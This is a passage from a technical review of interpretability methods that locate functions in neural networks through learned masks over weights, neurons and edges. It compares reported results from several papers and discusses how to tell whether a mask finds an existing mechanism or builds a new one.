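The experiment had no random control mask, so it does not show that these particular weights were necessary for good results. Zhu and colleagues did include one. They fixed each mask before training, using only the weights of DS-Qwen-1.5B. "Principal" weights are the half with the largest values in a simplified, low-rank version of each matrix. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of maths problems:

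| Trainable weights | Share | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Training the small or non-principal weights worked better than training the same number of random ones, but only by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 points after 500. Almost all the 1.5-point difference came from AIME24, a competition exam with 30 questions. On the other three test sets, the two masks differed by less than half a point. This is weak evidence that the choice of weights matters. These masks are also much larger than the sets of weights that usually change.

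The principal weights did worst, but rounding could also have contributed. They tend to be large, so at a learning rate of 0.000001 their updates take longer to register in bfloat16. Repeating the comparison with 32-bit weights would show whether they are less suited to learning or only slower to change because of rounding.

### Could almost any subset be enough?

Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) argue in *SliceFine* that any sufficiently large part of a pretrained model can be fine-tuned successfully. In their view, this works because the model already represents most of what a new task needs, and different parts of a weight matrix are similarly able to adjust the model.

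In one experiment, the researchers trained a random 10% of the weights in each matrix of RoBERTa-base. The reported scores on the GLUE language tests average 86.8, compared with 84.8 for full fine-tuning. Random masks also gave strong results with RoBERTa-large. The researchers then trained a random 1% of the weights in each matrix of four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They describe the accuracy as competitive but do not compare these runs directly with full fine-tuning of the same models.

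These results do not show that changing only 10% or 1% of the weights is enough, because the researchers drew a new mask at regular intervals and kept the changes made under the old ones. After K random masks of 10%, the expected share of weights updated is 1 − 0.9^K. They recommend 5 to 10 switches, or 6 to 11 masks, which would update an expected 47–69% of the weights.

The total share of weights changed may be much smaller for the larger models. In the paper's main maths experiments, training on 10,000 examples with four examples per update takes about 2,500 steps. If the random masks followed the same schedule and changed every 500 steps, training used five masks of 1% each, which together would cover about 4.9% of the weights. For the larger set of 170,000 everyday reasoning questions, the same calculation gives about 57%.

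Experiments with slices (adjacent rows or columns of a matrix) help separate the effect of moving the mask from the effect of its size. Kowsher and colleagues found that keeping a slice in one place throughout training lowered the GLUE score by only about 1.1 points compared with moving it. With slices five rows or columns wide, changing the position altered accuracy by at most about 1%. Slices with the most important weights, as ranked by the pruning rule Wanda, did about as well as slices with the least important ones.

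So a small fixed subset of weights can often learn a task, and for these tasks it seems to matter little which weights are in the subset. This supports the claim that training a few weights is enough. As with the biases of RoBERTa-base, though, it doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning stores the skill.

### Which of the changes matter?

Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues trained a mask over the weight update. Their masks mark which weights changed or which ones training may change, so they do not identify a smaller set of changes that carries the skill. A useful test has to leave out some of the changes, because grafting every changed weight recreates the fine-tuned model.

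Results from other models give some support to either answer. *Language Models are Super Mario* found that a small random sample of the weight changes can be enough to preserve a skill after rescaling. But the search for small grafts on RoBERTa-base failed after ordinary single-task fine-tuning with AdamW. Reinforcement learning commonly uses Adam or AdamW, so a skill in a larger model could depend on many small changes, even if most weights keep their original values.

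A first test that needs little compute could use the PPO model whose share of changed weights rose from 19% to 48%. About 28% of its weights changed by no more than 0.00001. Restoring those weights to their original values and measuring accuracy would show whether these tiny changes have a combined effect. If accuracy stayed the same, researchers could then train a mask on the other changed weights, 19% of the total, to look for a smaller graft.

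## What does the weight level show that neurons, heads and edges do not?

Csordás and colleagues mask single weights because they regard a neuron as a wire that only carries a number, while the weights do the computing. On this view, two functions can use the same neuron without sharing any computation. Masking whole neurons or attention heads would be simpler, since masking weights takes about as much memory as fine-tuning and selects hundreds of thousands of weights, too many for anyone to read through.

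Their example is the LSTM, which has neurons called gates that control what the network stores. Either the current input or the network's own earlier state can open a gate, each through its own weights. Grouping similar neurons, as earlier searches for modules did, cannot separate these two sets of weights.

### One neuron with two functions

Suppose a network has to raise an alarm if there is smoke or if a window is open. Weight a connects the smoke input to a neuron N, weight b connects the window input to N, and weight c connects N to the alarm. All three weights equal 1, each input is 0 or 1, and the alarm sounds if it receives at least 0.5.

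| Removed | Alarm for smoke | Alarm for window |
|---|---|---|
| neuron N | lost | lost |
| weight a | lost | works |
| weight b | works | lost |
| weight c | lost | lost |

A neuron mask can only keep N or remove it, so the two functions appear to have the same location. Weight masks trained for the keep test would select a and c for the smoke alarm, and b and c for the window alarm, with an IoU of 1/3. But removing a and c still disables both alarms, because both use c. Disabling only the smoke alarm requires a training loss that penalizes damage to the window alarm, like the maintenance terms in the fact-suppression method. Weight masks can therefore separate functions more finely than neuron masks, but not always completely.

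### Weight masks and neuron masks on the same facts

Bayazit and colleagues also ran their fact-suppression method with neuron masks, in which one entry switches all the weights connected to a neuron. The table shows changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small:

| Facts and mask | Selected share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
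| WordNet, neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet, random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet, weights | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet, neurons | 5.1% | +22,422 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| ConceptNet, random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

The neuron masks suppressed the target facts even more strongly than the weight masks did, but they also damaged other knowledge. On WordNet, perplexity on other facts rose by about 30%, nearly three times the increase from removing random neurons.

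The researchers suggest that the reason may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features. Removing the neurons that represent the target facts would also damage other facts. Single weights may also have several roles, but the researchers think weights could separate knowledge more finely than neurons can.

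A simpler explanation is that a weight mask has more freedom. It can reproduce any neuron mask by selecting exactly the weights of the chosen neurons. If training always found the best mask, weight masks would do at least as well as neuron masks on the training loss, with or without superposition. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has at least 768 incoming weights, so a weight mask has hundreds of entries for each entry in a neuron mask.

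The side effects were small on facts held back from training, so the weight masks did not simply memorize which facts to spare. But they might still have done better than neuron masks because they allow more choices. One could test this by dividing the weights into random groups, each as large as a neuron's set of weights, and training a mask over the groups. If neuron masks did better than these group masks, neurons would be meaningful units that are merely too coarse. If the two did equally well, the number of choices would more likely explain the weight masks' advantage.

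Neuron masks are more reproducible than weight masks. Two neuron masks trained on the same facts with different random seeds had an IoU of 34–44%, compared with 3–4% for weight masks. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger size of the neuron masks. But random masks selecting the same share of neurons or weights would have an IoU of about 2.4% for neurons and 0.7% for weights. The neuron masks overlap roughly 14 to 18 times as much as chance predicts, and the weight masks only 4 to 6 times.

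The neurons that all three seeds selected were also somewhat specific to the target facts. Removing them raised perplexity by 63.9 on the target facts and 3.5 on others. Removing the weights that all three seeds selected raised it by only 7.9 and 3.7. Neuron masks thus locate facts more consistently across seeds, although weight masks remove them more cleanly.

Strong suppression also does not necessarily mean that more knowledge is gone. Bayazit and colleagues matched 363 CommonsenseQA questions to facts. Under head tuning, removing the neurons for those facts lowered accuracy on these questions by 6.6 points, while removing the weights lowered it by 14.4. After LoRA or full fine-tuning, the models without those neurons scored 1 to 2 points higher than the intact model, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

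### Where the fact subnetworks are dense

The masks for GPT-2 small covered layers 7 to 12, and the weight masks selected the largest shares of weights in layers 7 and 12. They selected a larger share of the attention matrices than of the neuron blocks, and many of the selected attention weights were concentrated in particular heads. Bayazit and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that certain heads encode relations between meanings. The neuron masks selected the largest shares in the second matrix of each neuron block and in the attention layers.

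The density in layer 7 may depend on where the mask begins, because layer 7 is the first layer where the mask can interfere with a fact. Comparing the masks over all 12 layers and over only the top three could test this. If the dense region moved with the first masked layer, it would reflect the method more than where GPT-2 stores facts.

Masks trained with different seeds were dense in similar parts of the model but selected mostly different weights within those parts. The overlap in selected weights was highest in the last layer's attention output matrix, at 10–12%. The layers and heads involved are therefore the most reproducible part of the result, and a mask over heads might have found them too.

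### What the finer level costs

Wang and colleagues could draw their circuit of 26 attention heads as a diagram and describe what each group of heads does, such as copying a name to the output. A weight mask provides neither such a diagram nor an explanation of what any weight computes. Bayazit and colleagues also note that masks over single weights may be noisy, because many weights are redundant, and may overfit.

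A model has far fewer edges than weights. The version of GPT-2's graph used in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has about 32,500 edges, while the model's layers have roughly 85 million weights. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a circuit that leaves out 98.8% of the edges. The method also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

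An edge circuit treats each component as a whole. An edge into a block of neurons indicates that the block receives some information, but not which of its 3,072 neurons use it.

A weight mask does not fill this gap well, because it rarely switches off an entire neuron. A neuron stays active until the mask has removed all its incoming weights, as Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. A random mask that keeps 2% of the weights has about a one in five million chance (0.98⁷⁶⁸) of removing all the incoming weights of a neuron that has 768 of them.

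Haider and colleagues trained masks over blocks, heads and neurons together. On the name task in GPT-2, these masks removed 73.6% of the outputs of the first matrices in the neuron blocks and 59.9% of the outputs of the second, and accuracy was 95.8%. A mask over weights and edges removed at most 0.1% of either set of outputs, and accuracy was 93.1%.

The two methods remove components differently, however. The mask over weights and edges sets what it removes to zero. Haider and colleagues replace a neuron's value with its value on a similar sentence that has a different correct answer, so the replacement still carries everything the two sentences have in common. Their result shows that many neurons are unnecessary for choosing between the names, but not that GPT-2 could do the task with those neurons switched off.

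The coarser masks also need much less memory. Haider and colleagues could run their method on a model with 8 billion parameters using a single processor with 40 GB of memory, which is far too little to mask every weight of a model that size.

### Masking weights and edges together

A weight mask and an edge mask can also be trained on the same model, so that the edges provide the diagram and the weights show which parts of each component matter. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, did this with GPT-2 small, using the same random sampling and straight-through estimator for both masks. Their loss combines the keep test, a requirement that the rest of the model should fail at the task, and a penalty on size. The components in the table are blocks of neurons and the parts of attention heads:

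| Task | Mask over | Weights kept | Components kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| names | weights | 1.9% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| names | edges | 100% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| names | both | 1.8% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 100% |
| facts | weights | 3.6% | 96.4% | 100% | 98.2% |
| facts | edges | 100% | 84.4% | 3.2% | 96.6% |
| facts | both | 3.3% | 80.8% | 2.1% | 98.5% |

On the name task, the joint mask is as small as each separate mask and performs at least as well. The weight mask alone keeps nearly every component and, by design, every edge. For facts such as the capital of Canada, even the joint mask keeps about four fifths of the components, so the diagram is still crowded.

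In the subnetworks for facts, the neuron blocks kept more weights than the attention heads, especially in the lower layers. Most edges in the upper layers ran from neuron blocks to attention heads. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the lower layers retrieving a fact and the upper layers then selecting and transporting it. However, they compared the number of weights kept rather than the proportion, and GPT-2's neuron blocks have twice as many weights as its attention heads, which could explain part of the difference.

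They also compared the subnetworks for two similar grammatical tasks, matching a pronoun such as "themselves" to its noun in number and matching a pronoun to its noun in gender. The IoU was 18.3% for edges but only 0.9% for weights. They conjecture that edges guide a function while weights store the information it needs, so similar tasks use the same routes with different information.

The low overlap in weights only weakly supports this conjecture, because even Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks for identical facts overlapped very little. To support it, two masks for the same grammatical task would have to overlap far more than masks for different tasks.

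The edge subgraph for a task is not always unique either. Chen and colleagues searched for a second subgraph for the name task while penalizing any edge used in the first. Both subgraphs reached 100% accuracy. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, an IoU of 4.1%, compared with about 1.9% expected for random subgraphs of these sizes. Subgraphs found without the penalty would probably overlap more, but the result shows that a readable diagram can be one of several that work.

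Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, later applied joint masks to the speech models HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 on six tasks, including recognizing vowels and emotions. The weight masks kept 0.6–7.6% of the weights. Adding an edge mask removed at least 93% of the edges and changed test accuracy by −4.0 to +4.3 points compared with masking weights alone.

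The masked models often did better than the original encoder with a newly trained output layer. On vowels, for example, HuBERT's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.2%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a mask can adapt a model much as fine-tuning does, so these masks may have added ability as well as located it. The edge masks require a lot of memory because every component can receive input from every earlier one. HuBERT did not fit on a 24 GB processor until the researchers simplified the graph.

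### Skills spread over many neurons

If skills were confined to particular neurons, researchers could make a specialized model by deleting the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, first tested this on small networks that determined whether the sum of selected input bits was odd or even. Other input bits indicated which ones to add. The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least for one group of bits, then briefly retrained the network.

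Even after the researchers deleted as many neurons as one skill could tolerate losing, brief retraining could often restore part of the skill for a different group of bits. The two skills therefore shared neurons, though the amount of overlap depended strongly on the random seed. In some networks, deleting neurons while keeping one skill did remove the other.

Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. They estimated how much the loss would change without each neuron and deleted the neurons with the lowest estimates. After a moderate amount of retraining on Python, the pruned model did no better than one with neurons deleted at random. They conclude that the model does not have separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that this estimate can identify.

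The result fits the view that skills share neurons, but it does not show that masking weights would have separated the skills. The estimates of each neuron's effect matched the actual effect of deleting it only moderately well, and retraining can hide a difference between a good and a bad selection of neurons. The researchers also did not measure which abilities outside Python survived. Training a weight mask on Python and comparing it with a random control mask, without retraining, would test whether masking weights instead of neurons helps.

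### Components learned from the weights

Two functions can share a weight just as they can share a neuron. The matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 2) and the input (1, −1) into (4, −4). Suppose these are two separate functions. Both use all four weights, so removing any one weight changes both outputs, and no binary mask can isolate either function. But the matrix is also the sum of two simpler ones:

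| Matrix | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| B | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, −4) |
| A + B | (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | (4, −4) |

Removing B deletes the second function and leaves the first intact. A and B are rank-one matrices, like the change that ROME adds to a layer. Parameter decomposition tries to find such parts in a trained network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because gradient descent writes them there.

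The first version of the method used components as large as the whole network, so it required a lot of compute. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that requires less and tested it on small models with known mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

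The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of learned rank-one matrices, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each rank-one matrix is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, each rank-one matrix is multiplied by a number between g and 1, and the model's output should stay the same. A rank-one matrix with g = 1 must therefore stay unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. A penalty keeps g low wherever possible.

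The output has to stay roughly the same under every permitted combination of multipliers, which is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. For example, if one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. An ordinary mask with a size penalty could discard both parts, whereas this method counts both as important. Testing every combination is impossible, so the researchers draw some at random and use gradients to search for others that change the output as much as possible.

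The decomposition has about 10,000 active rank-one matrices, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token. Which ones it needs changes from token to token, whereas a weight mask selects one fixed set of weights for a whole task. The matrices are easier to interpret than single weights because each responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. Many are important only for a recognizable kind of text, such as certain forms of the verb "to be". The researchers traced how the matrices interact when the model chooses a possessive pronoun or closes a bracket. They also edited some by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions.

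In the attention layers, each part typically spans several heads, so a mask over heads would split one part among several heads and combine parts with different functions.

The reconstruction is still far from complete. Keeping only the parts with g above zero raises the model's perplexity from about 15 to 19, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after a 20-step search for harmful combinations of parts, and 25 after a 160-step search. Some supposedly unimportant parts can therefore change the output drastically in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable. They also found signs that some parts serve two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input is positive or negative.

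## How can one tell whether a mask found a mechanism or built one?

A mask has found a mechanism if the masked network computes its answers the same way the full network does. It has built one if it combines weights into a computation that the full network never carried out. The keep test can't distinguish the two, because it only measures whether the answers are right.

For example, suppose an untrained network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if it receives a sum of at least 0.5. Two connections with random weights run from each input to the output: 0.6 and −0.5 from x₁, and 0.7 and −0.8 from x₂. The weights nearly cancel out, so the full network always outputs 0. Keeping only some of them changes this:

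| Weights kept | Sum if only x₁ = 1 | Sum if only x₂ = 1 | Sum if both = 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | always 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | copies x₁ |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | OR |
| 0.6 and −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | x₁ but not x₂ |

A mask trained for OR would perform it perfectly, even though the network had never learned OR or computed it.

### Masks on untrained networks

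Zhou and colleagues derived their masks with 86% accuracy on handwritten digits from a trained copy of the same network, by keeping weights that became large in training without changing sign. They then trained masks directly and left all the weights at their random starting values. In a further version, they gave all weights in a layer the same size, so that only their signs were random, and scaled up the weights that the mask kept. If the mask kept half of a layer, for example, they doubled those weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best mask sizes:

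| Network and data | Mask on random weights | Mask on random signs, scaled up | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| three layers, digits | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

The digit network that reached 98.0% accuracy started with only random signs, so its information about digits can only have come from the mask. With a random mask, the untrained network stays at about 10%. A learned mask can therefore beat a random control mask by 85 percentage points without locating an existing mechanism.

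Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained similar results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept 30% of the weights of an untrained Wide ResNet-50, about 20.6 million, and reached 73.3% accuracy. ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million weights, reaches the same accuracy after ordinary training. A trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

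The researchers attribute this to the number of possible masks. If a given subnetwork performs the task with a tiny probability q, the probability that none of S subnetworks works is roughly (1 − q)^S. Even 40 weights have about 1.1 trillion subnetworks, so if one in a billion worked, about 1,100 would work. Real subnetworks overlap and so aren't independent, but the example shows how quickly the number of candidates grows large enough to make up for a small q.

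Another experiment supports this explanation. Ramanujan and colleagues made a network wider while keeping the number of selected weights constant, and accuracy rose. The additional weights were not part of the subnetwork, so they could help only by giving the search more options.

An ordinary mask chooses between a weight and zero, which is a special case of choosing among fixed values. *Slot Machines* (2021) assigns each connection two fixed random values and trains only the choice between them, which gives 97.0% accuracy on handwritten digits. With eight values per connection, accuracy is 98.2%.

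Results on untrained networks apply most directly to masks that keep a large share of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues found the best accuracy when they kept 30–70% of the weights and the worst when the share approached 0% or 100%. They point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. The masks for facts in GPT-2 select about 1% of the weights and the grafts on RoBERTa-base 0.01%, so these results are only weak evidence that those masks built a mechanism.

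However, a mask can build a new ability much more easily from a pretrained model than from random weights. The model already has features for recognizing words or shapes, and the mask may need to combine only a few of them in a new way. Mallya et al. and Zhao et al. both used masks to give pretrained networks new abilities.

### How much information can a small mask hold?

The number of ways to choose s weights out of N gives an upper limit on the information in a mask. In bits, it is approximately

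s · log₂(e · N/s).

Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights belong to a graft takes about 8,500 × log₂(e × 10,000), or 125,000 bits. The 8,192 training examples for QNLI each have one of two answers, so their labels contain at most 8,192 bits. In principle, the mask could hold about 15 times as much information as the labels.

The difference is larger for facts in GPT-2 small. Choosing 1.4% of 42.5 million weights takes about 4.5 million bits. Specifying one word from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the answers to the 14 target facts take about 220 bits, and the answers to the 9,751 other WordNet facts used in training take about 152,000. The loss compares whole probability distributions, so it provides more information than the answers alone, but the mask still has a lot of freedom.

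The actual freedom is smaller than these limits because many masks compute nearly the same function and training explores only a few of them. A graft of about 5,000 weights can encode up to 77,000 bits, yet Panigrahi and colleagues found that such a graft could not fit all the QNLI training examples.

Testing on new examples shows whether a mask has merely memorized its training examples, but not whether the mechanism existed before the mask. A graft that had stored only the QNLI training labels would get about 50% of new questions right, whereas the 0.01% graft got 84.7%. The 73.3% on ImageNet was also measured on photographs not used for training, yet that mechanism was certainly built. For the fact masks, even memorization is hard to rule out, because the target facts were the same in training and testing.

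The number of examples needed to train a mask is more informative. If a mask needed 100 examples to perform a task on a trained network, but 50,000 to perform it equally well on an untrained one, most of the ability must have come from training the network. He and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for grafts, because 64 examples per task were enough to train their masks. With two possible answers, 64 labels contain at most 64 bits. That is far too little to specify a skill from scratch, so the fine-tuned weights must have supplied most of it.

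### Do different runs select the same weights?

If a function has a single location, independent runs should select mostly the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts with three random seeds and report an overlap of 3–4%. This figure appears to be a three-way overlap, that is, the weights in all three masks divided by the weights in at least one. For random masks that each select a share p of the weights, its expected value is

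p³ / (1 − (1 − p)³).

Three random masks with p = 1.2%, the average for these masks, would have an IoU of only 0.005%, compared with about 0.6% for two. The three learned masks therefore overlap several hundred times as much as chance predicts, but only about a tenth of the weights in each mask are also in both of the others.

The 34–44% overlap for neuron masks also appears to be a three-way figure, with about 0.08% expected by chance. Neuron masks overlap far more than weight masks do, but they are not clearly more reproducible relative to chance.

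Some of this overlap is unrelated to the facts. Bayazit and colleagues also used the same seed to train masks for three different groups of facts, and these masks overlapped by 3.56%, almost as much as masks for the same facts. The method may therefore tend to select the shared weights for any WordNet fact. But masks with the same seed may also have had the same random draws during training, which could increase their overlap. Comparing masks that differ in both facts and seed would show how much overlap to expect from the method alone.

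The researchers then removed different combinations of the three masks from GPT-2 small. The table gives changes in perplexity, averaged over three WordNet groups:

| Weights removed | Selected share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one mask | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| in any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| in at least two masks | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
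| in all three masks | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

The paper reports exactly the same figures for combining masks across groups of facts as for combining them across seeds, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

Removing the weights common to all three masks raised perplexity by only 7.9, compared with 379.1 for removing a whole mask. If the figures do describe different seeds, they are evidence against the idea that each mask contains the same essential weights plus some random extras, because removing the shared weights should then have caused most of the increase.

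Redundant storage fits better because it would explain why the union of the masks has a much larger effect than any single mask. If many weights each add a little to the score of the right answer, one run might remove some of these contributions and another run different ones. Removing both sets would then lower that score further.

Two masks that share no weights could interrupt a single mechanism at different places, and their union could still do more damage than either mask alone. For example, if a signal passes through two steps in a row, halving it at either step leaves half of it, and halving it at both leaves a quarter. The union's greater damage therefore can't show whether a model stores a fact many times or once.

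Masks from separate training runs can overlap heavily. Csordás and colleagues found an average IoU of 93% between pairs of masks on small image classifiers. But high overlap doesn't prove that a location is unique, because both runs may find the same solution even when others would work. A stronger test is to penalize a second mask for reusing weights from the first, as Chen and colleagues did with edges in GPT-2. If the second mask works equally well, the first one is not the only location.

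### Removal masks can also build something

A removal mask starts from a function that the network already performs, so it can't create that function. But it can combine weights whose effects offset one another. Suppose a target fact and another fact each have a score of 2. Weight A adds 1 to both scores, and weight B subtracts 1 from the other fact's score. Removing both weights lowers the target fact's score to 1 and leaves the other fact's score at 2.

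| Removed | Score of target fact | Score of other fact |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |

The network has no weight that serves only the target fact. Weight A serves both facts, and weight B has nothing to do with the target. Removing both weights still affects only the target fact, so the mask looks perfectly specific, but that effect comes from the combination.

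The masks for GPT-2 seem to work partly in this way. In the table of combined masks, removing only the 0.1% of weights common to all three raised perplexity on ordinary text by 2.1. Removing all the weights in a complete mask, including these, raised it by only 0.4, so removing the other weights must have offset some of the damage. This holds whether the three masks differed in their seeds or in their facts.

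Bayazit and colleagues found further evidence when they gradually shrank the masks by putting back randomly chosen weights, 0.1% at a time. Perplexity on other facts and ordinary text first rose and fell only later, whereas the side effects would have declined steadily to zero if each removed weight had contributed a little to them. The researchers suggest that the masks had slightly overfitted to keeping this perplexity low, and that putting some weights back disturbed the balance.

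They also enlarged the masks by removing more random weights, 0.5% at a time. Small additions did not substantially restore the target facts. If suppression depended on a precise balance, disturbing it should have brought the facts back at least partly. The loss of the target facts is therefore more robust than the preservation of everything else.

Some of a mask's weights may be there only to limit side effects, so one cannot assume that all of the roughly 42,000 weights removed per WordNet fact are part of that fact. One could test this by restoring small groups of weights and measuring which groups bring the target facts back and which only worsen other predictions.

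Learned interventions on activations can have a similar problem. Some methods search for a direction in a model's activations, then change the activations along it to alter the model's behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found that such a change can produce the expected output through a normally inactive pathway, even though the model does not ordinarily use that direction for the behaviour.

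### What do the controls rule out?

Random control masks rule out the number of removed weights as the reason GPT-2 lost the target facts. But the experiments on digits showed that this control can't detect a mechanism the mask built.

Training a mask on an untrained network addresses that problem more directly. Béna and Goodman did this for their network with two halves and report that masks performed substantially better on the trained network than on the untrained one. They also limited each mask to 5% of the weights, which left less room to build a digit classifier. Lepori and colleagues used the same untrained-network control, and some of their results would have looked stronger without it.

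The untrained network also has to be a fair comparison. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they drew the random weights from a different distribution, even one whose spread differed only by a factor of √2. A mask might thus fail on an untrained network because its weights are poorly scaled, which would make the trained network look better. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would avoid this, since it keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

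Untrained and shuffled weights lack the useful features of a trained network, so a stricter control would be a network trained on everything except the function of interest. To test a mask for addition, for example, one could train a second network only on multiplication, with the same kind of inputs and outputs. If a mask made this network add as well as the masked original does, the original mask's success would be little evidence that the original network had learned addition.

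The removal test inverts the mask to check whether the full network uses the subnetwork. In the example with random weights, removing the weights 0.6 and 0.7 that compute OR leaves the network's output unchanged at 0, so OR played no part in its behaviour. A real mechanism can also fail this test if the network has a backup, so failure suggests, but does not prove, that the mask built the function.

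Zhou and colleagues used a different kind of inversion in pruning and retraining networks, pairing each rule for choosing weights with its opposite, such as keeping the weights that were largest after training versus keeping the smallest. Whenever one rule did better than random pruning, its opposite did worse. The rules must therefore have captured something about which weights matter. A trained mask rarely has a natural opposite of the same size.

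Testing facts in new wordings rules out a mask that disrupts only one sentence pattern, but not one that makes a particular answer less likely in every sentence.

The most direct test of whether a mask built a mechanism comes from Csordás and colleagues, who masked only about half of a network's layers. The test is less convincing if the unmasked layers can work with many kinds of input.

### Comparing masks with other measures

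A conclusion drawn from a mask is more credible if a method with different weaknesses supports it. Béna and Goodman compared their masks with two other measures of whether each half of their network specialized in its own digit.

One measure used a new output layer, trained to read a digit from one half of the network. At first, this worked very well even when the rest of the network was random, because the output layer could learn to recognize the digit itself. Masks on untrained networks have the same problem. For the output layer, the solution was to pass the information through only five neurons, which were enough to indicate the digit but not to transmit much of the original image.

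The other measure required no further training. It compared a half's activity across pairs of inputs in which one digit stayed the same and the other changed. If the half specialized in its own digit, its activity should have stayed nearly the same when only the other digit changed.

All three measures showed more specialization as the number of connections between the halves fell. This makes it unlikely that mask training created the overall pattern. But the mask measure showed specialization at far higher numbers of connections than the other two did, so the measures do not agree on how much specialization there was.

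### Tests with a known answer

In most trained networks, nobody knows which weights perform a given function, so there is no correct answer to compare a mask with. Researchers can create one by storing new information in weights they have chosen. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) inserted new text into a small subset of a language model's weights and tested whether five localization methods could find those weights.

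A second test used text that the models had memorized in pretraining. The true location of this text was unknown, so the test switched off the neurons that each method had selected and measured how much of the text the model forgot. Both tests ranked the methods similarly, and methods adapted from pruning did well in both. This agreement supports using removal tests when the true location is unknown. But even the successful methods selected neurons that also mattered for other memorized texts.

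These methods selected neurons, so the results may not carry over to masks over individual weights. A comparable test could train 8,500 randomly chosen weights of a language model on new facts, then search for those weights without access to the original model. The search could be scored by the IoU between the weights it finds and the trained weights. A low IoU would not always mean the search had failed, because the new facts would also depend on unchanged weights that carry the subject to the trained weights or the answer to the output.

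Edited facts already allow a partial test of this kind, since the exact change to each weight is known. Holmov and colleagues' mask for GPT-2 XL did badly on this test. It reversed most ROME edits but covered almost none of the change they had made to the weights.

Testing a method on a case with a known answer can also show that a benchmark is misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) examined sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. On artificial data with known features, they could reconstruct the activations well while recovering the true features poorly. On several standard benchmarks, versions with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones. The study did not test weight masks, but it shows why a good score means little without both a random baseline and a case where the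 answer is known.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

One might try to validate a location by editing the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea using causal tracing, which disrupts a model's processing of a fact's subject and then restores the original activations in one place. If the right answer returns, those activations help the model recall the fact. ROME's developers had used causal tracing to support their choice of middle layers.

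For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing result for a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer. Which layer was edited predicted the edit's success much better than how strongly that layer had responded to tracing. This was true even when the edit was designed to resemble the tracing experiment.

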